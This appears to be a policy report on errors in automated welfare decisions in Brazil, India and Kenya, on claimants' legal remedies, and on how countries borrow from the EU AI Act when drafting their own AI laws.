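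If the agency sends an official to each of the 68,000 homes, most families lose an hour. If it cancels first and waits for complaints, 49,000 entitled households go without until they win an appeal. A second test helps only if it makes different mistakes. An independent test with the same accuracy would cut the number of entitled households wrongly flagged from 49,000 to 2,450 and still catch 18,050 ineligible ones, but a second program that reads the same faulty vehicle register would make the same mistakes.

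### Brazil's automatic pension decisions

Brazil's National Social Security Institute (INSS) decides claims for pensions, maternity pay and other benefits. In the first half of 2025 its software completed 543,419 claims for six types of benefit and refused 280,231 of them, about 52%, according to the INSS internal auditors' report *Automação da análise dos requerimentos de benefícios* (2026).

One program uses machine learning to group similar claims and identify "scenarios", which are combinations of the applicant's answers, the attached documents and government data. Another program carries out the action assigned to each scenario, which may be to pass the claim to the benefit system for a decision, ask for a document or refuse the claim outright. The auditors found that the institute had no formal specification of these scenarios, so it would be hard to check whether they follow the law.

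The auditors examined 261 automatic refusals. In 110 of them (42%), the software refused the claim because the applicant's answers on the online form conflicted with the attached documents or the national register of contributions. An official would probably have noticed the conflict and asked about it. Some of these applicants may not have been entitled to a benefit, so 42% is not the rate of wrongful refusals. The software also refused some rural workers whose farm work still needed confirmation, although the rules required an official to look at such claims.

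Folhapress, a Brazilian news agency, reports that TCU found 13.2% of manual refusals in 2023 to be wrong, against 10.94% of automatic ones from January to May 2024. This suggests that the software did no worse than officials, although the periods differ and officials probably had harder claims, because the software passes those on. At an error rate of 10.94%, the software would have wrongly refused about 30,700 people in the first half of 2025.

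Automation may also have led the institute to refuse a larger share of claims. In 2023 CGU, the federal comptroller's office, linked the increase to the introduction of automatic analysis. The institute's internal auditors found that management had focused on expanding automation, with a target of 55% of completed claims in 2025, without a similar effort to improve quality.

People whose claims succeed can lose money too. The software counts only data it classifies as valid, so a worker with an unresolved gap in the record gets a smaller pension and may never learn that correcting the gap would increase it. On 10 June 2026 TCU gave the institute up to 180 days to change this, according to Grupo JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026). The institute must pay the undisputed amount and tell claimants about any problem whose correction could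 increase it. The period ends on 7 December 2026 if counted from the ruling.

### Telangana's record matching

The southern Indian state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to combine records from many government databases and check who qualifies for welfare. The system confused Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller who had died, with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car, according to the Pulitzer Center, an American organisation that funds journalism. Syed Ali's widow, Bismillah Bee, lost her right to subsidised food. Officials eventually accepted that this was a mistake but found another reason to refuse her, according to The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian investigative journalists. She had been waiting for more than seven years.

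The Caravan, an Indian magazine, reported during the pandemic that the state had told its High Court it had cancelled 1,861,171 ration cards since 2014. Not all of these cancellations came from Samagra Vedika, because the state was also removing duplicates after adding Aadhaar identity numbers to its food database. The state also rejected 142,086 new applications without notice, according to Pulitzer Center.

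The Reporters' Collective puts the number of people wrongly denied food at more than 15,000. That is less than 1% of the cancelled cards, but it is probably a minimum, since it is unlikely to include people who gave up or whose cards nobody rechecked.

Jayesh Ranjan, a senior state official, defended the system in South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*. He said it now filtered out up to 95% of spurious applications, compared with 84% before, and that officials personally checked genuine applicants whom it missed. Judging the system would also require knowing how many genuine applications it filtered out, which the 95% figure does not cover.

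No independent audit can supply that number. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika but could not get access to the system, and instead published its methodology and human rights findings. The evidence on the system is therefore mostly journalism, along with what the state has told the courts.

### Kenya's health contributions

Kenya's Social Health Authority (SHA), which replaced the national health insurer in October 2024, uses a formula to set the price of public health insurance. Households must pay 2.75% of their income. Employers deduct the money from salaries, but 83% of workers are in the informal economy, where the government has no reliable record of earnings. It therefore asks these households what their roof is made of, what kind of toilet they use and whether they own a radio, according to *Hiding Behind AI* (Mukami, Kirigia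 and colleagues, 2026), an investigation by the Kenyan newsroom Africa Uncensored and its partners.

The formula is a linear regression. Its designers used a 2021 survey of 17,000 households that recorded what each household owned and how much it consumed. They chose weights for 43 characteristics so that the weighted total came as close as possible to the logarithm of consumption per person. The authority applies these weights to each new household's answers, with separate sets for towns and the countryside. The characteristics explain only part of the difference between households, so the estimates cluster around the average. As a result, the formula tends to overestimate the income of the poorest households and underestimate that of the richest.

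Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that worked with Africa Uncensored and the Guardian, rebuilt the formula and tested it on survey households it had set aside. The household characteristics in the formula explained 66% of the variation in consumption in towns and 46% in the countryside. The rebuilt formula overestimated the consumption of 80% of the poorest households. One was an elderly couple in Murang'a County who sometimes skipped meals. A covered toilet, a radio and a year of vocational training raised their estimate, and their bill would have been more than 2.5 times what it should have been.

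This evidence comes from a journalistic reconstruction. The authority disclosed the variables and the type of formula but not the weights, so the system's actual error rates may differ. However, IDinsight consultants hired by the authority reached a similar conclusion shortly before the launch. They called the system "inequitable, particularly for low-income households" and warned that the survey was out of date. They expected their proposed adjustments to bring a slight improvement, but when Lighthouse Reports tested these, the share of households in the correct income band fell from 54% to 47%.

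David Khaoya, who worked on the system early on, told Mukami and colleagues that the government chose to assess the wealthy correctly even if this meant overcharging the poor. He reasoned that a rich person who is undercharged will never complain, while a poor person who is overcharged has an incentive to get the mistake corrected. This reasoning assumes that poor households know they are being overcharged and can prove it.

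The authority replies that it assesses 92% of informal households at 850 shillings (about 6.60 dollars) a month or less, according to *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* (Nyambura, 2026). But the old scheme charged a flat 500 shillings to informal workers who chose to join. By the authority's own figures, it now assesses more than half of informal households above that amount.

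The minimum payment of 300 shillings causes a separate problem. It equals 2.75% of income for a household earning about 10,900 shillings a month, but a household living on 6,000 shillings would pay 5%, even if the formula estimated its income accurately. The minimum also limits the harm from bad estimates, because overestimating a household's income doesn't raise its payment unless the estimate exceeds about 10,900 shillings.

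Few informal workers seem to be paying. *Kenya* (2026), a guide by the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, reports that 16.81 million people were registered as principal members at the end of March 2026, 12.6 million of them informal workers, but only 4.78 million members were active contributors. Employers deduct contributions from salaries, and if nearly all the 4.2 million salaried members paid as a result, fewer than one in 20 informal members did. The formula is only one possible cause, because some informal workers who didn't pay may have been able to but decided to wait until they fell ill.

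Kenya has also used a means test to decide how much support university students get. Education experts told The Star that the government had not tested the tool adequately (*Why the current needs-based university funding model fell short*, 2026). In July 2026 President William Ruto proposed replacing the model with funding for all students. This would stop poor students from being misclassified, but it would also subsidise rich ones.

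### Scoring children

Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation had access to the data behind the Latin American child-welfare model discussed earlier, whose accuracy score was misleading, so its auditors could examine choices that journalists and litigants seldom see. The model covers 3.9 million children and uses 280 variables from seven government sources, including criminal and education records. Each month it produces lists that local childhood offices in pilot areas use to decide which children to look at first.

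Officials described the score as a child's risk of having their rights violated, although the model predicts only separation from the family. The developers tried five possible outcomes and chose this one because the model could predict it best. The authorities leave many abused children with their families, so the score measures how closely a child resembles those separated in the past. Children the authorities have always overlooked are likely to get low scores.

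The developers deliberately left out whether a child was indigenous. Indigenous children still received higher risk scores on average, and the omission made the difference harder to monitor. Children with a relative who had passed through the child protection agency were almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. This may reflect a real danger, but it also means that one contact with the agency, justified or not, can raise the scores of a whole family. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although the developers had excluded them from the training data.

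An alert is supposed to bring support, so a false alarm should harm a family less than losing a ration card would, though most parents would probably not want the visit. The audit measured the scores but not how officials acted on them, so the harm to families is unknown. The report is still unpublished, and no remedy is known.

### Where a score reduced errors

Togo's government wanted to send emergency cash to poor people during the Covid-19 pandemic but had no register of who they were. Emily Aiken, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues trained a model on surveys and mobile phone records, because phone use gives some indication of how poor people are. They reported in *Nature* in 2022 that choosing recipients with the model wrongly excluded 4% to 21% fewer poor people than choosing them by area, the government's other option. A complete register of households would have done better than the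 model.

A ministry is right to compare a score with the realistic alternative, because a score with many errors can still help if the alternative makes more. Lighthouse Reports found that Kenya's formula overcharges poor people, but it did not compare the formula with other ways of setting contributions, so its findings do not show that every alternative would treat them better. An obvious alternative to test would be a low flat fee, with the state paying for people whom local health workers identify as destitute.

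Average accuracy can also hide large differences between groups. Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospital staff when a patient may be deteriorating, had processed more than 8.6 million patient visits by 2021. Galdon Clavell and Magaard's organisation published an audit of the system's predictions on 2,874 records from one hospital. The system missed only 5% to 6% of the patients who later died in hospital. But among patients aged 18 to 39, its alerts were right 68% of the time for men and 39% for women. The audit did not measure whether the warnings saved lives.

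### What a claimant has to prove

| | Brazil | India | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into court | A refused claim is enough, and small federal claims need no lawyer | A petition that the state removed an entitlement unlawfully | A petition or an application for review of the decision |
| Information from the agency | Clear information on the criteria for an automated decision | Official records, on request | Written reasons; without them, courts presume there was no good reason |
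| What the claimant must still show | Work or contributions missing from the national register | That the database is wrong | What the household really earns |

Claimants in Brazil have the easiest route. The contribution register counts as evidence in their favour, and the institute must give the court the documents it holds. Proving a claim is hardest for people whose work left few records, especially farm labourers. Claimants may also struggle to get a mistake corrected before they sue. In 2023 Brazil's federal public defenders complained that the institute did not let people reopen wrongly refused claims and made them wait 30 days to apply again.

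Indian law generally requires the state to hear people before it takes away an entitlement, but when an agency skips the hearing, it in practice shifts the burden of proof to them. According to the Pulitzer Center, people removed from Telangana's food lists had to prove that they were entitled to subsidised food. Bee therefore had to show that her late husband had not owned a car.

Kenya's Fair Administrative Action Act of 2015 is the strongest of the three on the duty to give reasons, because an agency that gives no reasons for a decision has to prove that it had some. But a household that disputes its contribution has to show how little it earns. Street traders rarely have documents for that, and the government adopted the formula because such documents did not exist.

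It would be fairer to make the agency prove the fact it relies on. In Telangana, the state would have to show that the car owner and the rickshaw puller were the same person, which it could do far more easily than Bee could disprove it. When setting contributions in Kenya, the authority could accept a sworn statement of income, countersigned by a community health worker, unless it had evidence that the statement was wrong.

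### Orders for disclosure, human checks and a halt

Courts can make an agency investigate its own system when it otherwise has no reason to. On 27 April 2022, India's Supreme Court told Telangana to carry out field checks on all the ration cards it had cancelled and to deal quickly with cardholders' complaints, Deccan Herald reported. It also asked the state's most senior civil servant to explain how the state had cancelled the cards. The petitioner's lawyer argued that the state had cancelled them without first hearing from the cardholders, according to The News Minute. A field check uses evidence from outside the databases, so it can catch errors that rerunning the software would repeat. But the order came years after many families had lost their rations, and in January 2024 Telangana was using the same technology for new cards.

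Colombia's Constitutional Court has gone furthest on disclosure. In ruling T-067 of 2025, it ordered the release of the source code of CoronApp, the government's Covid-19 app, to a citizen whose request officials had refused. It based the ruling on algorithmic transparency, which it derived from the right of access to public information. Researchers could now cite T-067 when requesting information about welfare algorithms. The Colombian organisation Fundación Karisma had to study Sisbén IV, the algorithm that classifies households for social programmes, without its code or data. Source code alone would not reveal wrongly matched records or the share of poor households that a system misclassifies, so researchers would also need error rates and the results of appeals.

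Kenya's journalists obtained the health formula without going to court. The authority ignored their August 2025 request until they complained to the Ombudsman, who ordered it to respond. It did so that November. For a newsroom or a small charity, this is much cheaper than a lawsuit.

Judges in Buenos Aires had technical experts examine a face recognition system that police could legally use only to find people on a list of fugitives. The court-ordered tests found that officials had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. The court declared the system unconstitutional in 2022. An audit of the software's accuracy alone could have missed this abuse, because the problem was whom officials searched for.

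In March 2026, Kenya's High Court held that the government had violated the rights to health and dignity by launching the new health insurance scheme before the systems were ready. The court let the scheme continue under its supervision. The judge ordered an action plan within 90 days, including fair and effective means testing for informal workers, and quarterly progress reports for a year (Gitonga, 2026, *SHIF rollout unconstitutional, court rules*). Some insured patients had been refused treatment or had paid cash, according to Capital FM's *What the High Court ruling on SHIF and IHITS means for Kenyans* (2026).

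The judge kept the scheme because more than 18.7 million people had already enrolled and cancelling it would have disrupted their care. The petitioners had sued in September 2024, before the launch, when a pause would have caused far less disruption. Another judge struck out a separate petition in June 2025 because other courts were already considering the same issues (The Star, 2025). A government that launches quickly can therefore make its system too big for a court to stop. In 2021 Kenya's High Court acted sooner, blocking the rollout of a national identity card until the government had assessed its effects on data protection.

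Supervision also needs a measurable standard. Gitonga and Capital FM both describe an order for fair contributions, but neither mentions a limit on how many poor households the formula may overcharge. The court could ask the authority to visit a random sample of 1,000 registered households each quarter, compare their real consumption with the formula's estimates and report the share overcharged in each income group. The results would give the judge evidence on whether the system was improving, and the authority would get the up-to-date survey data that its consultants said it lacked.

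## Borrowing AI laws from abroad

Kenya's High Court judged the health insurance scheme by the constitutional rights to health and dignity, since Kenya has no general law on AI. Brazil and India have none either. Governments that decide to write one usually draw on existing texts, most often the European Union's AI Act of 2024.

The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and places heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a public benefit. Chatbots and some other systems have only transparency duties. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), a comparison of international AI rules, explains that because the Act is an EU regulation, it binds companies directly and needs no national law to put it into effect.

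### Why governments copy, and what a copied clause needs

Copying saves time. Lawyers and engineers can spend months defining a "high-risk system", and 27 governments have already negotiated the EU's definition. Courts have done little to test that definition, because many of the duties in the EU's AI Act are new or not yet in force. Donors also encourage copying. Development agencies and international organisations pay for the consultants and workshops behind many national strategies, and consultants recommend the models they know.

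Market access is a weaker reason for copying the AI Act than it was for copying the GDPR, Europe's data protection law. The European Commission can declare another country's data protection law adequate, which lets companies send personal data there without special contracts. Brazil, whose 2018 data protection law follows the GDPR closely, obtained such a decision in January 2026. The AI Act offers no equivalent. It applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce output used there, so a Nairobi start-up with a customer in Hamburg has to comply whatever Kenyan law requires. Copying the Act would not give Kenyan start-ups any additional access to the European market.

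A copied clause also depends on institutions it doesn't mention. The EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The developer of a system that filters job applications is supposed to measure accuracy by published technical standards, sign a declaration and enter the system in a public database. A national authority can demand its technical documentation and order the system off the market, and the developer can contest the order in court. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it whom the authority can contact.

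If a country copies only the accuracy requirement, each developer decides what level of accuracy is appropriate. If it has standards but no trained staff, nobody reads developers' declarations of compliance. Some systems, mainly biometric ones and AI built into regulated products, may also need an outside assessor, and these are scarce in much of the South. Even a well-staffed authority will struggle to collect a fine from a foreign company that has no office, representative or assets in the country.

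### Two bills beside the EU Act

Brazil's Bill 2338 of 2023 grew out of a draft by a commission of jurists, chaired by a judge of the Superior Court of Justice. The commission gave the draft to the Senate in December 2022, when the EU Act was still a proposal. Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill is the work of Karen Nyamu, a nominated senator, and dates from 19 February 2026, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026), the Senate's official summary. The table compares both bills with the EU Act, using the version of the Brazilian bill that the Senate passed.

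| | EU AI Act | Brazil's bill | Kenya's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk classes | Banned, high-risk, transparency duties, the rest | Copied in part: excessive and high risk | Copied: unacceptable, high, limited, minimal |
| Bans | Listed in the Act | Mostly copied, with autonomous weapons added | Changed: the regulator decides which systems belong in the banned class |
| General-purpose models | Duties for all, more for those with systemic risk | Copied in outline | No rules in the official summary |
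| Regulator | National authorities and an EU AI Office | Changed: data protection authority coordinates existing regulators | Changed: a new AI Commissioner |
| Highest fine | 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Local: 2% of revenue in Brazil, up to 50 million reais per breach | Local: 5 million shillings, two years in prison, or both |
| Payment for training data | None; owners can refuse commercial use of their works | Local: developers pay rights holders | None in the official summary |
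| Jobs | No separate assessment | No separate assessment | Local: workforce impact assessment |

Kenya's AI bill follows EU law more closely in its definitions than in its penalties. The bill's text, which the Kenyan law firm Oraro reproduces with comments, defines a provider in 32 words. Of these, 28 appear in the same order in the EU definition, counting "AI" as "artificial intelligence". This count covers only one clause, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the bill. The EU definition covers systems supplied "for payment or free of charge", and a separate clause defines placing a system on the market. Kenya's bill omits both the phrase and the clause. A charity that gives courts free transcription software could therefore argue that it has placed nothing on the market, although the bill also covers anyone who puts a system into service.

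Kenya's bill departs most from the EU Act in its high-risk class. The EU Act lists particular uses within a field, and exempts some that only prepare a human decision. Kenya's bill names whole sectors, including healthcare, finance, education and agriculture. An app that tells farmers when to plant would probably fall outside the EU's high-risk class, but in Kenya it could need a risk assessment and a human rights assessment before launch. Regulations could narrow the class later, but until then developers would have to guess whether it covers their systems. The bill also includes a duty that applies to every system regardless of risk, which the law firm Bowmans criticises as arguably disproportionate.

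The bill's fines would burden small companies more than large ones. Five million shillings, about 39,000 dollars, could equal a start-up's annual revenue, but a multinational would hardly notice it. Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, reports that fines could also reach a percentage of annual turnover. The official summary does not mention this, though the bill lets the Commissioner impose administrative fines that later regulations would set. Directors who knew of an offence and failed to act with due diligence could go to prison, which threatens a founder in Nairobi much more than an executive in California.

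Other parts of the bill respond to Kenyan concerns. The bill would criminalise distributing AI-generated content that uses someone's face or voice without consent and is likely to cause harm. iAfrica links the bill to worries about deepfakes before future elections. It also reports that on 6 February, thirteen days before the bill was published, the High Court issued an order in response to a petition about the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI.

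Brazil's legislators changed more of what they borrowed. They took the ceiling on fines from Brazil's own data protection law, and they gave people affected by high-risk systems a right to contest decisions and ask for human review, which goes further than the EU Act's right to an explanation. Shortly before the Senate vote, they removed the recommendation algorithms of social networks from the high-risk list. The bill's borrowed ban on predicting crime from people's traits is already partly in force, because Article 10 of the CNJ's Resolution 615 closely resembles it.

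### Paying authors for training data

The largest local addition to Brazil's bill concerns copyright. EU law lets companies copy works for AI training unless the owners reserve their rights, and the AI Act requires model providers to respect those reservations and publish a summary of their training data. The Brazilian Senate's text would require developers to pay rights holders whose works they use in commercial systems. In *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, Caldero (2026) confirms that this duty was still in the bill in November 2026.

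Supporters of payment can fairly say that a Brazilian newspaper or songwriter has little hope of negotiating with a company in San Francisco, and that a right to refuse is little use to people who don't know a company has used their work. But a duty to pay would be easiest to enforce against companies that train models in Brazil. A foreign developer may have copied the work on servers abroad years before releasing its model in Brazil. Unless the final law requires payment for offering a model in the country, it could burden a local developer building a Portuguese model but not its foreign competitors.

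India is considering a similar idea, which neither country took from Europe. In December 2025 a commerce ministry committee proposed a compulsory licence that would let AI developers train on any lawfully accessed work but require them to pay royalties to its owners.

### Brazil's bill after the elections

The bill passed the Senate on 10 December 2024 and has been in the Chamber of Deputies since. On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week, according to Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy responsible for the Chamber's version, had not finished his report, and other business was blocking the agenda. Motta also wanted to reach an agreement first with the Senate, which has to vote again on any changes the Chamber makes.

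By July the Chamber had put off the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). Meanwhile, companies had to meet the electoral court's strict requirements on AI. In Lisbon in June, Ribeiro had argued for a "living law" on AI, as PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026) describes. He was still in charge of the bill in August, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). In early November, after the runoff, the bill was still in the Chamber, and no vote had been reported by early December.

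A new Congress takes office in February 2027. The Chamber shelves most pending bills when a legislature ends, but its rules exempt those that came from the Senate, so Bill 2338 should survive. It may get a new rapporteur, who could reopen questions that Ribeiro had settled.

Smaller bills have moved faster. On 23 June 2026 the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a text on consumer rights that merges three bills, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Companies would have to tell consumers when they are dealing with AI. A person refused credit by an automated system could have a person review the decision and, within the limits of trade secrecy, ask what criteria the system used.

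Brazil's 2018 data protection law originally included that right to review by a person, but amendments removed the reference to a person before the law took effect. As a result, a company can now answer a complaint about one program's decision by running another program. The committee's text is still far from becoming law. Because these bills began in the Chamber, they could lapse when the legislature ends unless they clear their remaining committees or their sponsors revive them. The same committee also approved a bill to apply data protection rules to the data that AI systems use, as Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial* reports.

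Brazil's Chamber of Deputies passed a digital markets bill in early December and sent it to the Senate, according to *Câmara aprova PL que permite regulação das big techs no Brasil* (Vilanova, 2026). The bill aims to increase competition and stop large platforms from favouring their own products. The government's September 2025 proposal borrowed the general idea from the EU's Digital Markets Act, but it would have the competition authority choose duties for each company, whereas the EU imposes one list of duties on every company it designates. The bill could matter for AI if a company uses its popular operating system or search engine to push its own assistant.

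### Kenya's committee and the case for waiting

Kenya's bill has fared worse. In October 2026 the Senate's committee on information and communication technology rejected it because, Ngugi reports, the committee found the penalties too harsh and the duties too heavy for a young sector. *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 4 December that the committee wanted the Senate to drop the bill and wait for a national policy before legislating. The full Senate can still disagree, but bills rarely get far without their committee's support.

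The committee had a good case against this bill. Many Kenyan developers are start-ups that adapt open-source tools for farming, health or lending. Imprisoning a founder for skipping a workforce assessment is disproportionate, particularly when the Commissioner has yet to publish guidelines on how to do one. Vellum's *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* reports that some critics had called the bill premature and too influenced by the EU. But several of the bill's worst features, including the sector-wide high-risk class and the prison terms, depart from the EU model.

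Waiting would also leave people with limited protection. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019, itself based largely on the GDPR, gives people some protection against automated decisions, but little when an AI system harms them without processing their personal data. A narrower bill could keep the public register of high-risk systems and the offence of harmful impersonation, and leave out the rest until the policy is ready. It would need to pass before the general election due in August 2027, because pending bills lapse when the parliament ends.

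### Guidelines in India, statutes in Vietnam and Peru

India has so far decided against an AI law. In governance guidelines published in November 2025, its information technology ministry recommended relying on existing statutes, including the Information Technology Act and the data protection law of 2023, and filling gaps as they appear. In February 2026 the ministry amended the rules under the Information Technology Act to require labels on synthetic images, audio and video, without waiting for a new statute.

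Existing law helps only when it is enforced, though. Bismillah Bee, whose family lost its ration card in Telangana, already had a legal right to a hearing before the state took the card away. India's approach would help people in her position more if the ministry also set a deadline for correcting automated decisions. The guidelines have no legal force, so departments face no penalty for ignoring them.

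Borrowing also happens within a country. The guidelines' seven principles come from a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, and one of them, "Innovation over Restraint", reappears as the heading of Regulation 17 in the Supreme Court's draft rules for courts. A principle written for banks may therefore shape how courts decide whether to adopt software.

Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law divides AI systems into high, medium and low risk, and developers classify their own systems. These classes resemble the EU's, but the law also has many provisions on state support for industry, such as a national AI fund. Operators of systems already in use have 12 months to comply, or 18 months in health, education and finance.

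Peru passed its AI law in July 2023, before the EU passed its own. The law is a few articles long and mainly promotes AI, with risk-based safety as one of its principles. In September 2025 the government issued a decree that lists prohibited and high-risk uses and phases in sectors over several years. This sequence let Peru's Congress set a direction with little effort. But companies had no usable definition of a high-risk system for two years, and the executive, not elected legislators, wrote the law's practical content.

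### Influence, selection or imitation

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the spread of European rules through the pull of the EU's market. Companies that have to meet a strict standard in Europe often find it cheaper to meet it everywhere, which gives them less reason to oppose similar laws elsewhere. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues that companies do not endorse European values merely by conforming to protect their sales. Nor does a ministry endorse them merely by copying the AI Act to please exporters, and its own citizens may have no particular reason to accept the result.

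The effect may also be weaker for AI than it was for data protection. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives one argument for this. Companies rebuilt their databases and consent systems to comply with the GDPR, and had no reason to maintain a worse version for other countries. An AI developer, however, can sell the same model everywhere and give full documentation only to European customers. On this view, Kenyan buyers get little from the EU Act unless Kenyan law entitles them to the same documents. Others reply that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much.

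Both arguments can be right about different duties. A seller can easily withhold a bias report on a recruitment tool from a buyer in Nairobi, but a safety filter trained into a large model arrives with the model. A country would therefore gain more by copying the EU's documentation duties than by copying its duties on developers of the largest models. Few countries outside the EU, the United States and China could enforce the latter anyway.

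Deliberate selection explains Brazil better than market pull does. Its senators kept the EU's basic structure but took the fines from domestic law, added payment for authors and left existing regulators in charge of their own sectors. India's ministry examined the European approach and decided against it. Imitation without capacity fits Kenya's bill better, especially the definitions it copied without their supporting clauses. TechCabal's *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026) describes the bill as borrowing heavily from the EU, and one of the bill's stated aims is to align Kenya with international standards. Yet deepfakes and a court case gave Nyamu local reasons to act, and a Kenyan committee stopped the bill before it became law.

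Schwab and colleagues offer the broadest evidence on how much force such rules have. They examined the rules of 20 jurisdictions, including Brazil, India, Kenya, Peru and rich countries such as Japan, Canada and Switzerland, on four subjects related to general-purpose AI: risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents. Sixteen had rules on at least three of the subjects, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated. The 22% is a rough measure because it counts a minor reporting rule the same as a major ban. Since the sample includes rich countries, weak legal force is not limited to poorer ones.

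### When the EU delays its own rules

In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI that other countries had been copying. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for the listed high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards in time, and several member states had been slow to appoint authorities.

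Europe's delay also holds up help that borrowing countries were counting on. If developers had given European customers full documentation from August 2026, regulators in Hanoi or Brasília could have asked for the same documents. Now many developers have no reason to finish them before late 2027. Countries that planned to adopt the European standards must wait or write their own.

Vietnam is the clearest example, because its deadlines now fall before Europe's. Existing AI systems in Vietnamese hospitals must comply by 1 September 2027, eleven months before the EU's duties reach AI in medical devices. Foreign suppliers will have to meet Vietnam's rules without the European paperwork, and some may ask for an extension or withdraw a product. Vietnam could avoid this by enforcing the duties that need no technical standard, such as notifying the ministry and keeping a person in charge, and giving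 suppliers more time to meet the others.

Brazil loses much less from Europe's delay. Under the Senate's text, most duties would apply two years after publication, so a law published in March 2027 would take full effect in March 2029, when Europe's rules should have been running for some months. Brazil's drafters can see which European standards work and refer to those. The delay also lets opponents of regulation ask why Brazil should impose duties that Europe found too hard to introduce on time. The best answer is that Europe postponed its high-risk duties but did not repeal them.

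### Pressure from Washington, offers from Beijing

The United States has openly tied trade to digital regulation since 2025. That July, the US Trade Representative opened an investigation of Brazil under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the government respond to unfair foreign practices with tariffs. The notice listed digital trade and electronic payments alongside ethanol and deforestation. Its digital complaints concerned liability for social media content and limits on sending personal data abroad, not the AI bill. In August, President Donald Trump threatened additional tariffs and limits on American chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory.

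The threat about chips could worry courts as much as trade ministries. India's Supreme Court has already had to wait for specialised processors for its SUPACE tool, and nearly every public AI project in the Global South depends on American chip designs at some point.

Trade agreements can limit AI laws for longer than threats can. Malaysia signed an agreement with the United States in October 2025 in which it promised not to make American companies hand over source code or other proprietary technology as a condition of doing business. Agreements often make exceptions for specific investigations, but a routine demand for access before a product goes on sale would be much harder to defend. According to TechCabal, Kenya's proposed Commissioner could inspect AI systems and their training data. Those inspections might also be hard to defend if Kenya signed such a clause in return for market access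 for its clothing exports.

There is little direct evidence that pressure has stopped an AI law in Brazil or Kenya. Brazil's Chamber passed the digital markets bill more than a year after the Section 301 investigation began, although American companies would be among those it affects most. Hugo Motta's public reasons for delaying the AI bill were domestic, and so were those of Kenya's committee, though legislators may not admit to fearing tariffs. Pressure probably has its strongest effect earlier, when a ministry decides which clauses to leave out of a draft.

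China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, released in Shanghai in July 2025, calls for helping developing countries with computing infrastructure, training and open-source models. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at the same event. The plan's emphasis on national sovereignty will appeal to governments tired of being told what to do by Brussels or Washington. It contains no model statute, so a ministry that accepts data centres and training still has to write its own rules on who can appeal against an automated decision.

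Most democracies would find China's domestic AI rules awkward to copy. China has regulated recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI separately, and its 2023 measures on generative AI require some services offered to the public to register and undergo a security assessment. A separate rule for each technology is quick to write, and a register is useful anywhere. But the 2023 measures prohibit content that threatens state power, so a government that copied them in full would gain a censorship tool. Countries can use Chinese technology without adopting Chinese law. Brazilian courts that use DeepSeek models, for example, are still subject to Resolution 615.

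### Borrowing within the South

Courts in the Global South often learn more from each other than from the EU, because they share problems that European courts have on a much smaller scale. Bhaskar and colleagues' white paper for India's Supreme Court studies Brazil's court tools, including VICTOR, and the group that prepared Kenya's judicial AI policy visited Brazil and India. Indian judges can learn from Brazil, but not from the text of the EU AI Act, how a register of AI systems works in practice, including how many projects courts leave out if nobody makes them register.

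This kind of borrowing can also go wrong. The white paper's entry on VICTOR, for example, may already have been out of date. Descriptions of foreign projects tend to come from launch announcements, so they rarely cover what happened later. A visiting delegation should ask to see error rates, maintenance costs and the tools the host has stopped using.

Institutions matter as much in borrowing from Brazil as in borrowing from Europe. Brazil's register depends on the CNJ's authority over almost every court, and India has no body with the same reach. Kenya's courts form a single hierarchy, which is closer to the Brazilian arrangement, and its judiciary could probably run one register for all of them with a handful of staff. It could also reuse Brazil's list of required fields after translating it from Portuguese.

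## Giving regulators the power and staff to act

Kenya's AI bill would create a new AI Commissioner, while Brazil's would make the existing data protection authority the coordinator. A government that writes AI rules must either create a new regulator or give an existing one more duties, and in both cases the regulator needs the power and staff to act.

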